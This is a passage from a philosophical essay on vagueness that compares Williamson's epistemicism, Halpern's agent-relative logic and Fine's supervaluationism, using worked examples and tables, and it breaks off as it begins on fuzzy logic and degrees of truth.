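Sorensen imagines two clones who start out short and grow at exactly the same rate, but one begins a moment before the other. It seems that the one who starts first must also be the first to finish growing tall. If so, there is a time when he is tall and his clone is not, though their heights differ by as little as we like, and "tall" has a sharp cut-off between those heights. Wright answers that starting first guarantees finishing first only if the word that marks the end of the process is no vaguer than the one that marks its beginning. Here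 the beginning is precise, because a clone has begun as soon as he is taller than he was, but the end is vague, because he has finished only when he is "tall".

Neither argument will persuade someone who already doubts that "red" has a cut-off. Williamson also defends epistemicism on the grounds that classical logic and its account of truth are simpler and more powerful than their rivals and fit better with theories in other fields. Wright quotes him as saying that it would be sensible to adopt epistemicism for the sake of classical logic even if philosophers had raised objections to epistemicism in which nobody could find a mistake. The gain is considerable, because the sorites paradox becomes an ordinary argument with a false premise, like the argument about the stadium that fails at 10,000, but whether it is worth having depends on what else one must then believe.

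### Knowing without knowing that one knows

One of those further beliefs is a general principle about knowledge, the KK principle. In its simplest form, it says that if one knows something, one knows that one knows it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*). The logician Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle in 1962 for a very strong concept of knowledge, which requires evidence that no further inquiry could overturn. Williamson argues that the principle conflicts with inexact knowledge. His argument runs as follows for a theatre with 100 people in it.

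1. Aron knows that there are not exactly 50 people.
2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. Aron also knows how limited his eyesight is. He knows that if there were exactly 51 people, he would not know that there were not exactly 50.
4. From 2 and 3 he can infer that there are not exactly 51 people, and so he comes to know it.
5. The same reasoning takes him from 51 to 52, and after 50 rounds he knows that there are not exactly 100 people.
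6. But there are exactly 100, and nobody can know what is false.

Williamson keeps line 3 and gives up the KK principle. His argument is not a sorites, where we accept the premise about one grain because "heap" is vague. According to Dutant's *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, Williamson derives the step from one number to the next, and the argument still works even if we make "knows" perfectly precise.

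*Brute Ignorance* contains a quicker version. Suppose Aron knows that there are at least 80 people but does not know that there are at least 81. For all he knows, then, there are exactly 80. But he knows that if there were exactly 80, he could not rule out 79, and so would not know that there were at least 80. So for all he knows, he does not know that there are at least 80, although he does.

The conclusion is stronger than the observation that people often fail to reflect on what they know because, as Dutant points out, it applies to any possible being, however idealised. Dutant also notes that each further level of knowledge requires another margin. If the margin is one inch, someone who knows that a tree is not 10 inches tall cannot know that he knows it unless the tree is at least 12 inches tall.

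### Does the margin follow the fact or the estimate?

Halpern rejects line 3, using the example of a robot with a sweetness sensor. The sensor can be off by up to four grains, so a cup with 16 grains can produce a reading of 2, the normal reading for 20, but a cup with 15 grains cannot. If the robot knows this and gets a reading of 2 from a cup with 16 grains, it knows that the cup does not contain 15. If the same cup had produced a reading of 1, the robot could not have ruled out 15. The robot's knowledge therefore depends on both the reading and the number of grains, but Williamson's premise mentions only the number.

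Dutant turns this into a rival account of margins. He uses Williamson's example of Mr Magoo, who has poor eyesight and estimates the height of a tree, and assumes that Magoo is never wrong by more than an inch. On Williamson's requirement, Magoo cannot know that the tree is not 101 inches tall if its actual height is within an inch of 101. On the revised requirement, he cannot know this if his estimate is within an inch of 101. The table shows which of these requirements prevents Magoo from knowing this for each combination of height and estimate. A dash marks a combination that cannot occur.

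| Magoo's estimate | Tree is 98 | Tree is 99 | Tree is 100 | Tree is 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | – | – | both | both |
| 100 | – | revised only | both | both |
| 99 | neither | neither | Williamson's only | – |
| 98 | neither | neither | – | – |

The requirements differ in two cases. When the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo estimates 99, he could not have made that estimate for a 101-inch tree, so Dutant allows him to know that the tree is not 101 inches. When the tree is 99 inches and he estimates 100, the estimate is compatible with 101, so on Dutant's requirement he does not know that the tree is not 101 inches. Both requirements ensure that Magoo never knows the exact height. But if the margin depends on the estimate, knowing that the tree is not 99 inches doesn't imply that it is not 100, and the chain of inferences cannot start.

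This seems to me the right diagnosis of idealised cases, in which the observer knows exactly how large her errors can be. Dutant admits that the one-inch limit is a simplification, but Williamson's argument does not need it, since a smaller margin that Magoo knows about would do. Dutant also does not think that the KK principle always holds. In Halpern's logic, an agent who reports something always reports that she reports it. Dutant adds estimates of estimates, which can also be wrong. Suppose Magoo's estimate is 100 inches, so he knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall. For all he can tell, though, his estimate may have been 99, in which case he would not have known this. So he knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall without knowing that he knows it.

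Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, accepts the margin but allows Magoo to use it only once. Magoo looks at a clock that shows 12:17 and can see that the minute hand is not at 00. An expert tells him that his eyesight has a margin of one minute, so he infers that the hand is not at 01 either. He learned this partly from the expert, and the margin for his eyesight applies only to what he learns by sight alone. If God told Magoo that the hand was not at 16, he would know it, even though for all he knew it might be at 17. A defender of Williamson can reply that the new knowledge has its own margin. Cohen grants that it may, but sees no reason why that margin should also be one minute on the clock face.

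Other critics reject safety altogether. In an example from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I drink pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. She very nearly lost, and if she had, she would have put a tasteless poison in my glass. I seem to know that the water is pure, yet I could easily have been wrong. According to Dutant, Williamson has replied that such cases count at most against a general principle of safety, not against the limited margins his argument uses. That reply is fair, since the example gives no reason to think that Aron can tell 100 people from 99.

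The KK principle may fail even if all these critics are right about margins. In another example from *Brute Ignorance*, Nora has a timetable that assigns each of 100 classes to one of two rooms, and she learns that exactly one entry is wrong. It seems that she knows the room for at least some of the classes but cannot know which ones. Her evidence is equally good for every class, so there are no better and worse cases for a margin to separate. *Brute Ignorance* concludes that it is indeterminate which classes she knows about. So some of our ignorance about what we know may not come from ignorance about the world.

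### "Clearly tall" and "definitely reports that he is tall"

Halpern considers the KK principle a side issue for vagueness, and he shows that his logic can reproduce much of Williamson's while keeping the principle. Williamson's logic has an operator *C*, which stands for "clearly". His models have a fixed number α and a distance between every two worlds, and *C*φ is true in a world if φ is true in every world within distance α of it. Williamson suggests calling φ vague if φ can be true while *C*φ is false.

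Suppose TW counts as tall from 180 cm upwards, the distance between two worlds is the difference between his heights in them, and the margin α is 4 cm. At 184 cm he is clearly tall, because he is at least 180 cm in every world within the margin. At 183 cm he is not clearly tall, because he is only 179 cm in some world within the margin.

*DR*, which combines "definitely" and "reports" in Halpern's structures, gives the same result. Suppose an agent's estimate of TW's height is off by at most 2 cm, which is half of α. She reports that he is tall only if her estimate is at least 182 cm, since otherwise he might be under 180 cm. If he is 184 cm, her estimate is at least 182 cm, so she will always report that he is tall. If he is 183 cm, she may estimate 181 cm and report nothing. So *DR*(Tall), like *C*(Tall), holds only if he is at least 184 cm. Halpern proves that the two operators agree on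 every proposition whose truth depends only on the objective state.

"Clearly" and *DR* also agree when repeated. TW is clearly clearly tall only from 188 cm, and *DRDR*(Tall) holds only from 188 cm. Yet an agent who estimates his height at 182 cm reports that TW is tall and reports that she reports it. On Halpern's account, the margins can therefore grow with each repetition, as Williamson wanted, while the agent has full access to her own reports.

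But the example does not capture what is special about "tall". The threshold is the same in every world, and the agent only has difficulty judging TW's height. The arithmetic would be the same if "tall" were replaced with "at least 180 cm tall", so the example is like the case of counting a crowd. To represent vagueness as Williamson understands it, we have to keep TW's height fixed and let the threshold vary by up to 4 cm. With the actual threshold of 180 cm, he is tall at 182 cm, but he would not have counted as tall had the threshold been 183 cm. As before, he is clearly tall only from 184 cm. The operator *C* works equally well whether the height or the meaning of "tall" could easily have been different, so its logic does not distinguish the two cases.

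### Do margins explain why nobody can find the cut-off?

Williamson's explanation requires that the thing we are ignorant of could easily have been different. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that it sometimes could not. Suppose a theatre always admits exactly 100 people, under rules it would never relax. Aron, who doesn't know the rules, glances round and knows only roughly how many people are there. If he believes that there are not exactly 99, his belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false, because there could not easily have been 99 people. Safety therefore cannot explain why he doesn't know that there are not exactly 99. Mahtani rejects two responses to such cases, where the relevant quantity is the same in all close cases, and finds Williamson's account of inexact knowledge uncompelling.

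The objection implies that epistemicists need the meanings of vague words to be unstable. If the cut-off for "tall" would have stayed at exactly 180 cm through every small change in usage, margins for error would not explain why we cannot know it. Williamson thinks that small changes in usage move the cut-off. That gives him an explanation of our ignorance, but he has to accept that the cut-off depends on details of usage that nobody could survey.

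Sorensen agrees that there are hidden cut-offs but rejects this explanation. He thinks that a borderline statement can be true although nothing in the world makes it true, and that this is why no inquiry can discover its truth. Williamson (2007), in *Knowledge within the margin for error*, replies that Sorensen's criticism concerns the wrong margin for error principles, and briefly criticises the idea of such "truth-maker gaps". The principles are easy to confuse. A principle about nearby colours explains why we cannot classify a patch at a glance, but only one about nearby meanings could explain why we still cannot classify it once we know its colour.

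Wright makes much the same point with a row of canes that runs from under 5 feet 6 inches to over 6 feet 6 inches, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last. Nobody can tell by looking which is the last cane under 6 feet, and a margin for error explains why. But anyone can find out with a tape measure, so the margin explains only why looking fails. With "tall", we can measure everybody and still not find the cut-off, and we have no idea what other method to try, or even what would justify a guess about where it is.

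He also argues that margins leave part of our ignorance unexplained. They may explain why we cannot know that the patch at 49 is red and the patch at 48 is not, but we also cannot know that the cut-off does *not* lie between 50 and 51. I think Williamson can answer this by appealing to nearby meanings. "The patches at 50 and 51 are both red" is true if the cut-off is 49, but it would have been false if usage had put the cut-off at 51, so it fails the test for knowledge just as "The patch at 50 is red" does. The example of the canes is harder to answer. An epistemicist can say that we learn about canes and people with a tape measure, but could locate the cut-off for "tall" only by working out exactly how usage determines meaning. Wright would then ask why we could never do that.

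### What could fix the cut-off?

Williamson holds that the physical facts settle who is thin. According to his supervenience thesis, which Halpern quotes, if two people have exactly the same measurements, even in different possible situations, then either both are thin or neither is. Halpern rejects this thesis and calls the rejection central to his approach. In his structures, whether someone is thin also depends on the judge's state, so one man can be thin when another with the same measurements is not, and the same man can be thin in one judgment but not in another.

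Halpern treats a judge's standard as part of what decides whether the man is thin, while Williamson can treat it as part of what decides what "thin" means. If Ann and Bob had different cut-offs for "thin", Williamson could say that they were using one word for two properties, and that a man's measurements settled whether he had each one. But then Ann and Bob would not be contradicting each other, just as two shoppers don't contradict each other when they use "my limit" for different sums. To treat their argument as a real disagreement, Williamson needs them to share a cut-off, which he looks for in how their whole linguistic community uses the word.

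The supervenience thesis does not by itself imply that there is a sharp cut-off. A supervaluationist can accept that people with the same measurements must receive the same verdict, since this is true on every way of making "thin" precise. So epistemicism needs a further step from the community's use of the word to one particular cut-off. Wright thinks the most fundamental objection to epistemicism is that there is no account of this step. He asks what in our intentions, our practices or the causes of our utterances could make "tall" begin at exactly 5 feet 10 13/31 inches.

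Williamson answers that meaning supervenes on use, which means that a word's meaning could not be different unless people used the word differently. He does not think there is a recipe for calculating meaning from use, and he allows that the dependence may be chaotic, but he adds that other theories of vagueness have no recipe either. Rosanna Keefe, who defends supervaluationism, replies that identical exam scripts must get identical marks, but we can't work out the pass mark from that requirement. Her comparison seems to me decisive against using supervenience to argue for a cut-off, though it does not show that there is no cut-off.

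In 1999, answering objections from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, Williamson added that reference can be settled by default. If use and environment are not enough to include a man among the bald, that is enough to exclude him. Suppose we introduce the word "dommal" by saying just that it applies to all dogs and to no non-mammals. Most people would say that we have left open whether a cat is a dommal, but Williamson had already accepted that, on this sort of view, it is not one. Wright compares a committee that has agreed to interview Jones and to interview nobody without a doctorate, and has then adjourned. It would be odd to infer that Dr Smith will not get an interview.

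The default works well enough for "dommal", because it is clear which animals the rules include. With "bald", it is unclear whether usage has done enough to include a given man. A rule that excludes everyone whom usage does not include will draw a sharp line only if there is already a sharp line around those whom usage includes. Williamson has a better reply in the same 1999 paper: his opponents face a similar problem. If "bald" has an area of indeterminacy, many slightly different areas are candidates, and something has to select one. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the area has exact limits, but others can deny that it has any.

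Deliberate vagueness shows clearly why epistemicism is hard to accept. Someone judging by eye whether a sofa will fit through a door 3 feet 1 inch wide should say that the sofa looks "about" 3 feet wide. "About" seems to make her claim less precise, but epistemicists must hold, as Wright points out, that it replaces one precise claim with another, whose limits she does not know and cannot find out. Epistemicists can reply that people often mean more than they know, as when someone intends to drink water without knowing what water is. Wright dismisses the proposal as "an invitation to a kind of semantic mysticism". He thinks that the cases differ, because people who use "water" intend its nature to be discovered by inquiry and have some idea of how it could be, whereas nobody who says "Stand roughly here" thinks that there is an exact boundary to look for.

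### Two kinds of ignorance

If the epistemicists are right, no uncertainty comes from meaning, because meaning always fixes a cut-off. In the stadium, Ann and Bob don't know how many people are there. With the patch, they know where it falls on the scale but don't know where "red" begins.

The two kinds of ignorance still differ. People can test their judgement of crowds against turnstile figures, learn how large their errors usually are, and allow for them. Halpern's robot could rule out 15 grains in the same way, by allowing for the known limits of its sensor. Nobody can test their judgement of "red" like this, because there is no record of the true cut-off to compare it with. More careful measurement removes the danger that we are wrong about the number of people, but not the danger that our words might easily have meant something slightly different. An epistemicist can therefore keep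 Halpern's contrast between the crowd and the patch, but must explain it by what prevents knowledge in each case, since he holds that there is a fact to know in both.

Williamson warns that the distinction between the two kinds of fact is only approximate, because speakers and their habits are part of the world. Consider the sentence "'Jack is bald' is true if and only if Jack is bald". If people had used "bald" differently, the right-hand side would have had a different meaning. The left-hand side would have kept its meaning, but the sentence it describes would have had different properties, so for that side the change in usage is a change in the world. Williamson does not think this is a reason to abandon the distinction. He compares it to treating an object's shape and colour as independent when calculating probabilities, a simplification that we can correct later, and he expects it to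 work best for single words such as "bald".

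## If there is no cut-off, what makes a borderline claim unsettled?

Epistemicists think we have trouble with the reddish-orange patch because "red" has a cut-off that we cannot know. Supervaluationists think it has no cut-off. In the classic statement of their view, Fine describes vagueness, very roughly, as "deficiency of meaning". On this view, English speakers have settled enough about the meaning of "red" to decide some cases, but not this one.

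Fine gives three versions of his invented predicate "nice", which applies to whole numbers, and marks them with subscripts.

| Predicate | Rules | What the rules do | Fine's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice₁ | *n* is nice₁ if *n* > 15; *n* is not nice₁ if *n* < 13 | leave 13, 14 and 15 open | under-determined, so vague |
| nice₂ | *n* is nice₂ if and only if *n* > 15; *n* is nice₂ if and only if *n* > 14 | give two answers for 15 | over-determined, so ambiguous |
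| nice₃ | *n* is nice₃ if and only if *n* > 15 | decide every number | general |

The rules for nice₂ would contradict each other in a single definition, so Fine treats them as separate definitions, as a dictionary does with two senses of a word.

He adds that the sentence "There are infinitely many nice₃ twin primes" is possibly undecidable but certainly not vague or ambiguous. (Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 17 and 19.) Even if mathematicians could never prove or refute it, the rule for "nice₃" would still decide every number. The sentence is like the claim about the stadium in this respect. By contrast, anyone can learn the rules for "nice₁" in a few seconds, but no further work with them will settle whether 14 is nice₁.

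Someone could settle whether 14 is nice₁ by stipulating that it is, and Fine would call this an extension of the word's meaning, not a change in it. Sorensen's riddle about decapitation suggests that such a decision changes the subject. But Fine claims only that the word's meaning allowed the decision, not that the decision would reveal an answer that was already there. A decision about words would not help anyone find out how many people are in a stadium.

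### Drawing the line in three places

A precisification of "red" gives it a sharp cut-off while keeping what speakers have already settled, so clearly red things still count as red and clearly yellow things as not red. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every precisification, and superfalse if it is false on every one. Fine identifies truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity, so a sentence true on some precisifications and false on others is neither true nor false.

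The patch at position 50 is on a scale that runs from clear yellow at 0, through orange, to clear red at 100. Suppose there are just three precisifications, on which red begins at 46, 49 or 53, and that orange always ends where red begins.

| Sentence | Red from 46 | Red from 49 | Red from 53 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is red | true | true | false | neither |
| The patch is not red | false | false | true | neither |
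| The patch is red or not red | true | true | true | true |
| The patch is red or orange | true | true | true | true |
| The patch is red and orange | false | false | false | false |
| If a patch at 48 is red, so is this one | true | true | true | true |

"Red or not red" comes out true although neither half does. Each precisification makes one half true, but not always the same half. The last three rows depend on what Fine calls penumbral connections, logical relations that hold even among borderline claims. For example, if we move the line for "red", the line for "orange" moves with it.

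Fine uses these connections to argue against simply adding a third truth value, "indefinite", to true and false. He imagines a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "The blob is red" and "The blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both, but "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite. If the value of an "and" sentence depended only on the values of its parts, these two sentences would have the same value. Supervaluationists can give them different values, because some precisifications make the blob pink and small but none makes it pink and red.

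### The same pattern in the stadium

Now suppose that a spectator's evidence leaves open three possibilities, that there are 9,700, 10,200 or 10,600 people in the stadium. On a standard logical model of knowledge, she knows a sentence if and only if it is true in every possibility her evidence leaves open. So she does not know whether there are at least 10,000 people or fewer, but she does know that one or the other is true. If we replace "precisification" with "possibility left open" and "supertrue" with "known", the first three rows of the table describe her situation.

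Logicians use the same definitions for vagueness and for partial information. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) presents supervaluations as a standard treatment of the latter. The treatment starts with some sentences marked true or false and others undetermined, then considers every way of filling in the rest. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on all these completions. The completions only have to preserve what is already determined, so one could make a patch both red and orange. Fine would exclude that completion as inadmissible.

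Halpern observes that his two operators, "definitely" and "reports", resemble supervaluations, because each requires a sentence to be true in every world of a certain kind.

The stadium differs from the patch because one of the three numbers may be the actual size of the crowd, and one of them is if the spectator's evidence is not misleading. Counting the people would identify it. On Fine's account, red does not actually begin at 46, 49 or 53, so there is no cut-off for an inquiry to find. Halpern's model falls between these cases because each agent has an actual cut-off at any moment, but other agents need not share it.

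List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, make the role of an actual cut-off explicit. They treat precisifications as perspectives and ask how to combine their verdicts, as a committee combines votes. Majority voting can go wrong. If two of three perspectives make a patch red and two make it small, but only one makes it both, the majority will call it red, call it small, and deny that it is red and small. List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets these five conditions:

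- It works for every combination of perspectives that obey classical logic.
- It counts as true whatever follows from true sentences.
- When all the perspectives agree about everything, it adopts their verdicts.
- It decides each sentence by looking only at the verdicts on that sentence.
- It gives every perspective some influence on the outcome.

A rule that follows one perspective and ignores the others meets every condition except the one about influence. List and colleagues call this rule a dictatorship and relate it to the epistemic theory of vagueness, which holds that only one way of making a vague term precise is correct. An epistemicist will therefore not accept the condition about influence, because they think incorrect cut-offs should have no influence on what is true. List and colleagues also note that perspectives may conflict because of unclear meanings, incomplete information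 or the facts themselves, and that the problem of combining them has the same structure in each case.

*Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2016) suggests that we can also tell the sources apart by what we learn from them. Learning that Ethel is borderline short tells us something about her height, while learning that it is unknown whether she is short supposedly tells us nothing about it. But ignorance can be as informative as borderline status if we know how accurate the observer is. Suppose an observer whose estimates are never off by more than 500 cannot tell whether a stadium holds 10,000 people. Then the true number must be within 1,000 of 10,000.

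### Is supertruth the same as truth?

Sorensen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an objection from Williamson that resembles his argument for bivalence. It combines "The patch is red or not red", which supervaluationists accept, with the principle that "The patch is red" is true if and only if the patch is red (the T-schema). Together they imply that either "The patch is red" or "The patch is not red" is true. But neither sentence is supertrue, so it seems truth cannot be supertruth.

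Fine answers by distinguishing two notions of truth. The first, which he writes as "true" with a subscript T, obeys the T-schema and is exactly as vague as the sentence we apply it to. On each precisification, one of the two sentences about the patch is true in this sense. The second is ordinary truth, which Fine defines as being *definitely* true in the first sense. Williamson's argument works for the first notion, but supervaluationists deny its conclusion only for ordinary truth.

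Fine compares a vague sentence to an ambiguous one, such as "John went to the bank" when John has gone fishing. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" means a river bank or a money bank, but neither half is true on both readings. According to Sorensen, Michael Tye objects that an ambiguous sentence is not true as it stands just because it would be true on every reading. Fine can reply that the comparison is only partial. An ambiguous sentence is like several pictures laid on top of one another, while a vague one is like an unfinished picture with notes on how to complete it. He thinks we grasp the possible completions together, without having to identify any of them.

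The distinction makes the theory consistent, but people ordinarily treat "It's true that the patch is red" and "The patch is red" as interchangeable, and under Fine's ordinary notion of truth they are not interchangeable in borderline cases. Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin avoid this problem by not identifying truth with supertruth. However, they can then say only that a borderline sentence is neither definitely true nor definitely false. An epistemicist can say the same, meaning that the sentence is true or false but nobody can know which.

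### Which rules of inference survive?

In *Supervaluationism and logical revisionism*, Williams examines another complaint of Williamson's, that supervaluationists lose familiar rules of inference once their language contains "definitely". Let "definitely red" mean red on every precisification, and call an argument globally valid if its conclusion is supertrue whenever its premises are. The inference from "The patch is red" to "The patch is definitely red" is then globally valid. Conditional proof lets us assert "If A, then B" whenever B follows from A, so we should be able to assert "If the patch is red, it is definitely red". But this conditional is false of the patch at 50 on the precisification where red begins at 46. The patch is red on that precisification, but it is not definitely red, because red begins at 53 on another. Contraposition, argument by cases and *reductio ad absurdum*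 fail in related ways.

Fine had noticed in 1975 that conditional proof fails, and his paper contains a substitute. If there is no higher-order vagueness, B follows from A exactly when "If definitely A, then B" is valid. Rosanna Keefe accepts that the old rules fail and argues that this is tolerable.

One could instead define validity locally, so that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true on every precisification that makes its premises true. The step from "red" to "definitely red" is then invalid, and the rules still hold. Varzi (2007) argues for a local definition in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, though he notes that global ones are far more popular.

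Williams objects to local validity with a version of the sorites. People accept that the first patch in a series is red and the last is not, but they reject every claim of the form "This patch is red and the next is not". Supervaluationists can approve of this combination, because none of the rejected claims is supertrue. On each precisification, however, one of them is true. So local validity, when extended to arguments with several conclusions, makes it incoherent to accept the claims about the two ends and reject all the others.

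Williams prefers to keep global validity and question the step from "red" to "definitely red". His models include extreme interpretations, such as one on which a man of 6 feet 8 inches is short. To be true, or "supertrue", in a model, a sentence need only be true on the interpretations that the model selects as sharpenings. In some models, "definitely" also depends on interpretations outside that selection. A sentence can then be supertrue without being definitely true, so the step is not logically valid and the counterexamples do not arise. Williams admits that his argument depends on a disputable assumption about logicality.

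Delia Graff Fara showed that the rules can fail even without a special word like "definitely", if good reasoning may rely on background facts as well as logic. Williamson (2018) builds on her result in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*. For example, if the possible cut-offs run from 46 to 53, "The patch is red" is supertrue only of patches at 53 or above. Someone who knows this can safely reason from "It is red" to "It is at 53 or above". But if red begins at 50 or lower, "If it is red, it is at 53 or above" is false of the patch at 50. This example does not use "definitely", so changing the logic of that word does not help.

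The failures don't show that the vagueness has a semantic source either. Whenever an agent in Halpern's model reports that the stadium holds at least 10,000 people, she also reports that she reports it. But if she is unsure of the number, she does not report "If it holds at least 10,000, I report that it does". This conditional fails in the same way as the one about "definitely", even though the question about the stadium has an answer.

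### A cut-off that nobody can name

Supervaluationists, like epistemicists, reject the main premise of the sorites paradox. On each precisification of "bald", there is a largest number of hairs a bald man can have. So "For some *n*, a man with *n* hairs is bald and a man with *n* + 1 is not" is supertrue, although no instance of it is. Sorensen questions the "ontological honesty" of this claim, because the supervaluationist says that there is a cut-off but, when pressed, adds that there isn't really a sharp threshold.

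Fine thinks that people resist the claim partly because any particular cut-off would be arbitrary. He points out that something similar is true of the straw that breaks a camel's back, which has nothing to do with vagueness. But the camel case is like the stadium case. We may not know which straw will break the camel's back, but we could find out by adding straws, and one particular straw would make the general claim true. No particular number does this for "bald". Fine explains this by what he calls truth-value shift, where a different number makes the claim true on each precisification.

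Williams calls this feature of supervaluationism distinctive and perhaps disturbing, and it extends to simple sentences. It is true that the patch at 50 is red or orange, but it is not true that it is red, and it is not true that it is orange. The claim that there is a cut-off is in effect a long "or" sentence with one part for each possible cut-off. Anyone who rejects that claim on the principle that a true "or" sentence needs a true part must also give up "red or orange". Fine concedes that "red or not red" is counterintuitive for borderline cases, but he thinks that an adequate account of penumbral connections requires it.

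### Where does the borderline region begin?

The example of the three precisifications allowed cut-offs from 46 to 53, but one might ask why it did not allow 45. Sorensen compares this to twilight, which lies between day and night but itself has no clear beginning. If it is unclear where the borderline cases begin, some cases will be borderline cases of borderline cases. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

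Some philosophers doubt that there are borderline borderline cases, where it is unclear whether something is borderline. Diana Raffman takes it as evidence against them that people do not talk about them. Defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline", as they avoid repeating "million", because the repetition is confusing, not because it is meaningless.

Fine represents higher-order vagueness by adding levels. Suppose one admissible range of cut-offs for "red" runs from 46 to 53 and another from 45 to 54. The patch at 53 is definitely red on the narrower range but not on the wider one, so "The patch at 53 is definitely red" is itself a borderline claim. Fine chooses a cut-off, then a range that contains it, then a set of ranges that contains that range, and so on. He calls such a sequence a boundary. A sentence is definitely true at a boundary if it is true at every boundary that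 is admissible relative to the first.

The levels change the logic of "definitely". If there is only one range, any claim that is definitely true is also definitely definitely true. With unlimited levels, a claim can be definitely true without being definitely definitely true, although any claim that is definitely true is still true.

But the levels do not remove every sharp line. Fine observes that one can still call a sentence true if it holds at all admissible boundaries and treat anything doubtful as a clear borderline case. To avoid a sharp line here, one must say that the set of admissible boundaries is intrinsically vague. Keefe accepts this and explains "admissible" in vague language. This is consistent, but it means that supervaluationists cannot explain vagueness in wholly precise terms.

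Halpern finds Fine's levels awkward. In his logic, as in the single-range version of Fine's, "definitely" implies "definitely definitely". He thinks the interesting question is whether an agent would definitely *report* that something is definitely red, which he writes *D*ᵢ*R*ᵢ*D*ᵢ Red. One can then ask whether *D*ᵢ*R*ᵢ*D*ᵢ*R*ᵢ*D*ᵢ Red holds, and so on.

Suppose again that Ann's cut-off drifts between 45 and 55, so patches from 55 upwards are definitely red for her. Suppose also that she can misjudge a patch's position by up to 2 and allows for that error.

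| Formula | True of patches from |
|---|---|
| *D*₁ Red | 55 |
| *D*₁*R*₁*D*₁ Red | 59 |
| *D*₁*R*₁*D*₁*R*₁*D*₁ Red | 63 |

She reports "definitely red" only when her estimate is at least 57, and only patches of 59 or above are certain to give her such an estimate. The same reasoning adds another 4 at the next level.

The increases come entirely from Ann's errors about position. If she knew exactly where each patch was, all three formulas would hold from 55 upwards. Even someone who knows the exact position of every patch may still be unsure where the definitely red ones begin. As with TW's height, the thresholds would also rise for a precise predicate such as "holds at least 10,000 people", so Halpern's higher levels have an epistemic source. Fine's levels are closer to what people mean by higher-order vagueness, because they remain even when the judge knows every measurement.

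In 2020 Fine rejected the idea that a single case can be borderline in itself. Sorensen explains that Fine now thinks indeterminacy belongs to a range of cases. Someone who judges a series of patches one by one must suspend judgment somewhere, but she need not do so at any particular patch. Fine still holds that nobody can deny "The patch is red or not red" of a single patch, but he denies the conjunction of all such claims about a whole series because he thinks it implies a sharp cut-off. Williamson objects that the resulting logic rejects even more innocent inferences than intuitionistic logic, an alternative to classical logic. If Fine's current view is right, any explanation of what makes the claim about one patch unsettled must mention the other patches.

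### Definitions that leave the source open

Weatherson was once a supervaluationist and now calls the theory false, but his neutral definition of vagueness as indeterminacy grew out of it. The original idea was that a predicate is vague if some object falls under it on one precisification (one way of making the predicate precise) and not on another.

His definition also covers words that are not predicates. Suppose a person counts as tall above a certain cut-off height. "Doubly tall" could mean more than twice the cut-off, and "bigly tall" could mean that the person's height divided by the cut-off is big. "Bigly" is vague, unlike "doubly", which is precise, but it is hard to say what a sorites series for "bigly" would be.

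In another example, a predicate has borderline cases but no border. Weatherson stipulates that women under 170 cm are determinately not tall and women over 180 cm determinately are, and defines "tall₁₇₉" as "tall or shorter than 179 cm". If the cut-off for "tall" is 175 cm, every woman satisfies this predicate, since those who are not tall are shorter than 179 cm. Yet a woman of 179.5 cm is a borderline case, because it is indeterminate whether she is tall. A supervaluationist would instead say that it is unsettled whether every woman satisfies "tall₁₇₉", because some admissible cut-offs lie above 179 cm.

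Weatherson's neutrality has a limit. If "indeterminate" just meant "unknown", the phrase "the number of people in the stadium" would be vague whenever nobody had counted them, since nobody would know which number it denotes. An epistemicist who adopts the definition therefore has to say which kind of ignorance makes a term vague, which brings back the question of where vagueness comes from.

In *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023) set aside the question of whether vagueness is epistemic, that is, a kind of ignorance. In their standpoint semantics, a standpoint is the set of precisifications that fit a particular point of view. If Ann's standpoint allows cut-offs for "red" from 45 to 49 and Bob's allows those from 51 to 55, the patch at 50 is red on all of Ann's precisifications and on none of Bob's. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez remark that such systems resemble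 logics of knowledge and belief, but hold that their analysis does not depend on whether vagueness is epistemic.

They apply the idea to a dry region with a valley that has recently become slightly moister. Some people say the region is still one desert, and others say the valley now separates two deserts. They can disagree about this even if nobody is wrong about the rainfall, although somebody might be. To resolve the disagreement, two geographers must first find out whether they need to measure the rain again or agree on how dry a desert must be. The logic of standpoints is the same in either case.

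## Is a degree of truth the same as a probability?

When a patch is borderline red, supervaluationists say that "The patch is red" is neither true nor false. Degree theorists give the sentence a number from 0 (plainly false) to 1 (plainly true), such as 0.5. A spectator who cannot tell whether a stadium holds at least 10,000 people may also give a probability of 0.5 that it does. The rules for calculating the two numbers differ when one combines sentences with "and" or "or".

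The best-known degree theory in computer science is fuzzy logic, which grew out of the fuzzy sets that Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not, whereas a fuzzy set is a function that gives each thing a degree of membership from 0 to 1. Bezdek (1993), in *Fuzzy Models*, compares the numbers from 6 to 8 with the numbers close to 7. Only one function fits the numbers from 6 to 8, the one that gives 1 to every number in the range and 0 to the rest. For "close to 7", we might want 7 itself to get 1, nearer numbers to get higher values than distant ones, and numbers equally far from 7 to get the same value. Infinitely many functions fit that description, and Bezdek leaves the modeller to choose one that suits the application.

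### The rules for "not", "and" and "or"

In the usual version of fuzzy logic, three rules give the degrees of longer sentences:

- If A is true to degree *x*, "not A" is true to degree 1 − *x*.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the degrees of A and B.
- "A or B" has the larger of the two.

Rules like these are truth-functional, meaning that a compound sentence's degree of truth depends only on the degrees of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives this as the reason fuzzy logic differs from probability theory, in which the probabilities of two sentences do not determine the probability that both are true.

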